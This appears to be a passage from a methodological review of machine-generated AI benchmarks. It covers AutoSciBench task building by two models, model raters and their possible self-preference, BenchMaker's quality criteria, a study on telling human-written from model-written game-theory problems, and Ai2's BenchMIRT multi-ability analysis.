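In one task, the solver must count molecules by their genetic barcodes. In the original data, counting the distinct barcodes gave the right answer. The revised data included sequencing errors that made some molecules appear under several barcodes, and all three attempts counted the errors as extra molecules. This revision plausibly made the task a better test of scientific analysis, since real sequencing data contains such errors.

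Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each built 50 tasks per field, and each did every job in its own version of the process. Ten solvers then took the tests. In biology, their average accuracy was 79.8% on the human-made benchmark, 57.4% on Opus's tasks and 74.1% on Sol's. In materials science, the figures were 95.7%, 70.2% and 77.6%. The headline falls of 22.4 and 25.5 points are for Opus's tasks only. The falls on Sol's tasks were 5.7 and 18.1 points.

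### Two generators as raters

Opus and Sol also rated the tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the answer was checkable, whether the task was useful to science, and whether it suited agents. These are their averages over the three criteria:

| Field | Rater | Human-made tasks | Opus's tasks | Sol's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Opus | 3.24 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
| Biology | Sol | 3.13 | 3.77 | 4.35 |
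| Materials | Opus | 2.39 | 3.90 | 3.97 |
| Materials | Sol | 2.70 | 3.85 | 4.16 |
| Imaging | Opus | 1.89 | 2.86 | 3.81 |
| Imaging | Sol | 2.57 | 3.28 | 4.24 |

Both raters scored the generated tasks above the human-made ones in every field. Each also scored the other's tasks at least 0.64 points above the human-made ones, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the result. Opus rated Sol's tasks above its own. There may still be a little self-preference. In biology, Sol rated its own tasks 0.58 points above Opus's, while Opus put that gap at 0.12. The two raters' estimates of the gap differ by an average of 0.24 points over the three fields.

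The two models may agree because they share a bias. Both may rate long, elaborate tasks of the kind that models write more highly than a scientist would. The criteria also resemble the goals of the process that built the tasks, which kept revising them until the same model judged them checkable. Scientists could provide a more independent check by rating a mixture of tasks without knowing which were generated.

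The criterion of suitability for agents is also unfair to MatTools, the human-made materials benchmark. The sample came from its code-generation questions, which scored only 1.39 on this criterion. They scored 4.76 on having a checkable answer, compared with 3.49 for Opus's tasks and 3.93 for Sol's. The generated materials tasks were harder but less clearly checkable, although *AutoSciBench* concludes that the added difficulty did not reduce measured quality.

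The raters' scores for individual tasks also correlated well, at 0.74 to 0.87 depending on the criterion. These figures seem to combine human-made and generated tasks, so a wide spread in quality could inflate them, just as a wide spread in model strength inflates correlations between tests. The correlation for usefulness was 0.90 in materials science, where the average ratings of human-made and generated tasks differed by more than 2 points, and 0.59 in biology, where they differed by less than 1 point.

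### Scores that depend on the builder

The solver results provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. These are the two builders' average scores over the three fields:

| Solver | Opus's tasks | Sol's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |

Sol leads by 15 points on Opus's tasks and trails by 3 on its own. With about 150 tasks from each builder, chance would rarely produce a swing this large. The pattern is the opposite of generator self-bias. The process favours tasks that the builder failed to solve, so each test partly measures its builder's weaknesses.

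Across all ten solvers, the two tests have a rank correlation of 0.83, which rises to 0.93 when Opus 4.8 and Sol are left out. This suggests excluding the builder from the ranking, or using a solver during construction that won't take the final test.

Solver rankings on the generated biology tasks agree moderately with those on the human-made biology benchmark, CompBioBench. The rank correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.76 for either builder's tasks, and falls to 0.67 without Claude Haiku 4.5, by far the weakest solver. Some CompBioBench scores come from a leaderboard that used different settings, which may have lowered the correlation.

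Ambiguity could explain some of the difficulty, since Opus's tasks were both the hardest and the least clearly checkable of the generated tasks. But it probably isn't the main cause, because most of the answer keys are probably correct. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the builders, matched the key on about 81% of Opus's tasks.

None of these comparisons shows that the scores predict useful scientific work. To test that, researchers could give the same agents real analyses from a laboratory and check whether the agents with higher scores made fewer errors. Pombal and colleagues also call the link between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness an open question.

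### BenchMaker's ten criteria

Yuan and colleagues developed a broader checklist for their generator, BenchMaker:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Validity | Correct keys; relevance to the requested skill |
| Diversity | Varied wording; varied meaning; different questions defeating different solvers |
| Difficulty | Accurate difficulty labels; a hard enough top level |
| Whole test | Agreement with a human-made test; stable results when the request is reworded; low cost |

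They first applied it to questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from a simple prompt. These maths results use MATH as the human-made test. The first two rows are scores from o3-mini, scaled to give MATH a 1, so a generated test can score above 1.

| Measure | MATH | Simple prompt | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct keys | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Variety of wording | 8.03 | 7.11 | 8.93 |
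| Correlation of difficulty labels with actual difficulty | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Error rate on the hardest questions | 65% | 57% | 65% |
| Correlation with scores on MATH | – | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The simple prompt produced many wrong answer keys, repetitive questions and unreliable difficulty labels, and its hardest questions weren't hard enough. It did best on relevance, but a relevance score doesn't measure coverage. If all 500 questions in a maths test were about fractions, each would still be relevant to maths. The diversity criteria help with this, though they don't show whether any important topic is missing.

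The results also show why agreement with a trusted test can't replace checking the answer keys. The last improvements to BenchMaker made the questions harder and raised the correlation with MATH from 0.85 to 0.93, while the score for correct keys fell from 0.99 to 0.92.

A model judge doesn't catch all the faults either. People reviewed 80 BenchMaker questions and found three with wrong answer keys and three that were confusing, or 7.5%. The judge flagged five questions, but only three of them were among those six.

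### Plausible one at a time, different as a set

Reading individual questions can establish that a test looks right, which is called face validity, but it may not reveal how a whole set differs from what experts would write. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, studied this at Northwestern University with undergraduate problems in game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. They collected problems from professors and had GPT-5 write others from either a short or a long prompt. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote all the problems in one style and wrote all the solutions.

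The evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each classified 40 problems as written by a human or a model. Their average accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, and they misclassified 55% of the model's problems as human-written.

Golub and colleagues then pooled all 2,680 answers. They shuffled the "human" and "model" labels among the problems 10,000 times and found that fewer than 2% of the shuffles matched the answers as well as the true labels did (*p* = 0.014). The difference was clearer when evaluators saw solutions (*p* = 0.002) and not significant when they didn't.

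These pooled results are weaker than they look. Evaluators' actual accuracy was 50.9%, compared with an average of 48.8% when the labels were shuffled. If half the labels in each shuffle had been "human", the shuffled average would have been 50%, whatever the evaluators answered. The pooled shuffles probably contained too few "human" labels because the experiment had one set of human problems and two sets of model problems. Evaluators saw about equal numbers of human and model problems and leaned towards answering "human", so the shortage of "human" labels lowered the shuffled accuracy. The actual 50.9% is unremarkable compared with 50%, and none of the three experimental conditions gave a significant result by itself.

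There is better evidence that the problems themselves differ systematically. A simple statistical classifier, using nine features such as word and equation counts, identified the source of 67% to 70% of problems it hadn't seen. The most consistent indicator was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for human-written problems, 1.66 for those from the long prompt and 1.96 for the short one.

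Golub and colleagues interpret this as human problems requiring more reasoning relative to the amount of set-up. But the solutions were about equally long, at 293 words for the human problems and 299 and 312 for the model's. The main difference is that the model's problems were longer, at 188 and 165 words compared with 149. In a test of language models, that extra text could make the score depend more on reading. The experiment shows that checking problems one at a time can miss a pattern across the set, but it doesn't show that the model's problems were worse.

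### Inferring abilities from the answers

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the US research institute released in September 2026, looks for such patterns in solvers' results. It extends the kind of model that MathDuels uses, where one ability and one difficulty determine the chance of success. BenchMIRT allows several abilities, and estimates how strongly each question depends on each of them. With two abilities, a standard form is

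*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*))

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the solver's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much the question depends on each, and *d* is its difficulty.

Suppose a question from a safety test has weights of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with *d* at 0. A solver with a safety level of 1 and a reasoning level of −1 has a 23% chance of success. A solver with those levels swapped has a 77% chance. The less safe solver is more likely to succeed on this safety question because it reasons better.

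Ai2 applied the method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but a few did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. A low score may mean that a model lost track of who was who in a story, not that it relied on a stereotype. HarmBench's questions about harmful requests reflected safety much more than its questions asking for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did.

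An evaluator could check a generated test with the same approach, by giving many solvers the new questions along with trusted tests of the named skill and of likely side skills, such as reading or following a format. If the questions in a generated chemistry test depended mainly on reading, the evaluator could shorten or replace them. The evaluator could also compare the weights for questions from different generators to see whether one tends to write questions that require an unwanted skill.

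This works only if the solvers' results distinguish the skills. Ai2's collection included separate tests of maths, science and general knowledge, yet the analysis grouped them all under general reasoning. A similar analysis might not separate chemistry from history, because models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Adding solvers of similar overall strength but different specialities would help. The method also needs many solvers. With only ten, as in AutoSciBench, estimates for individual tasks would be very uncertain.
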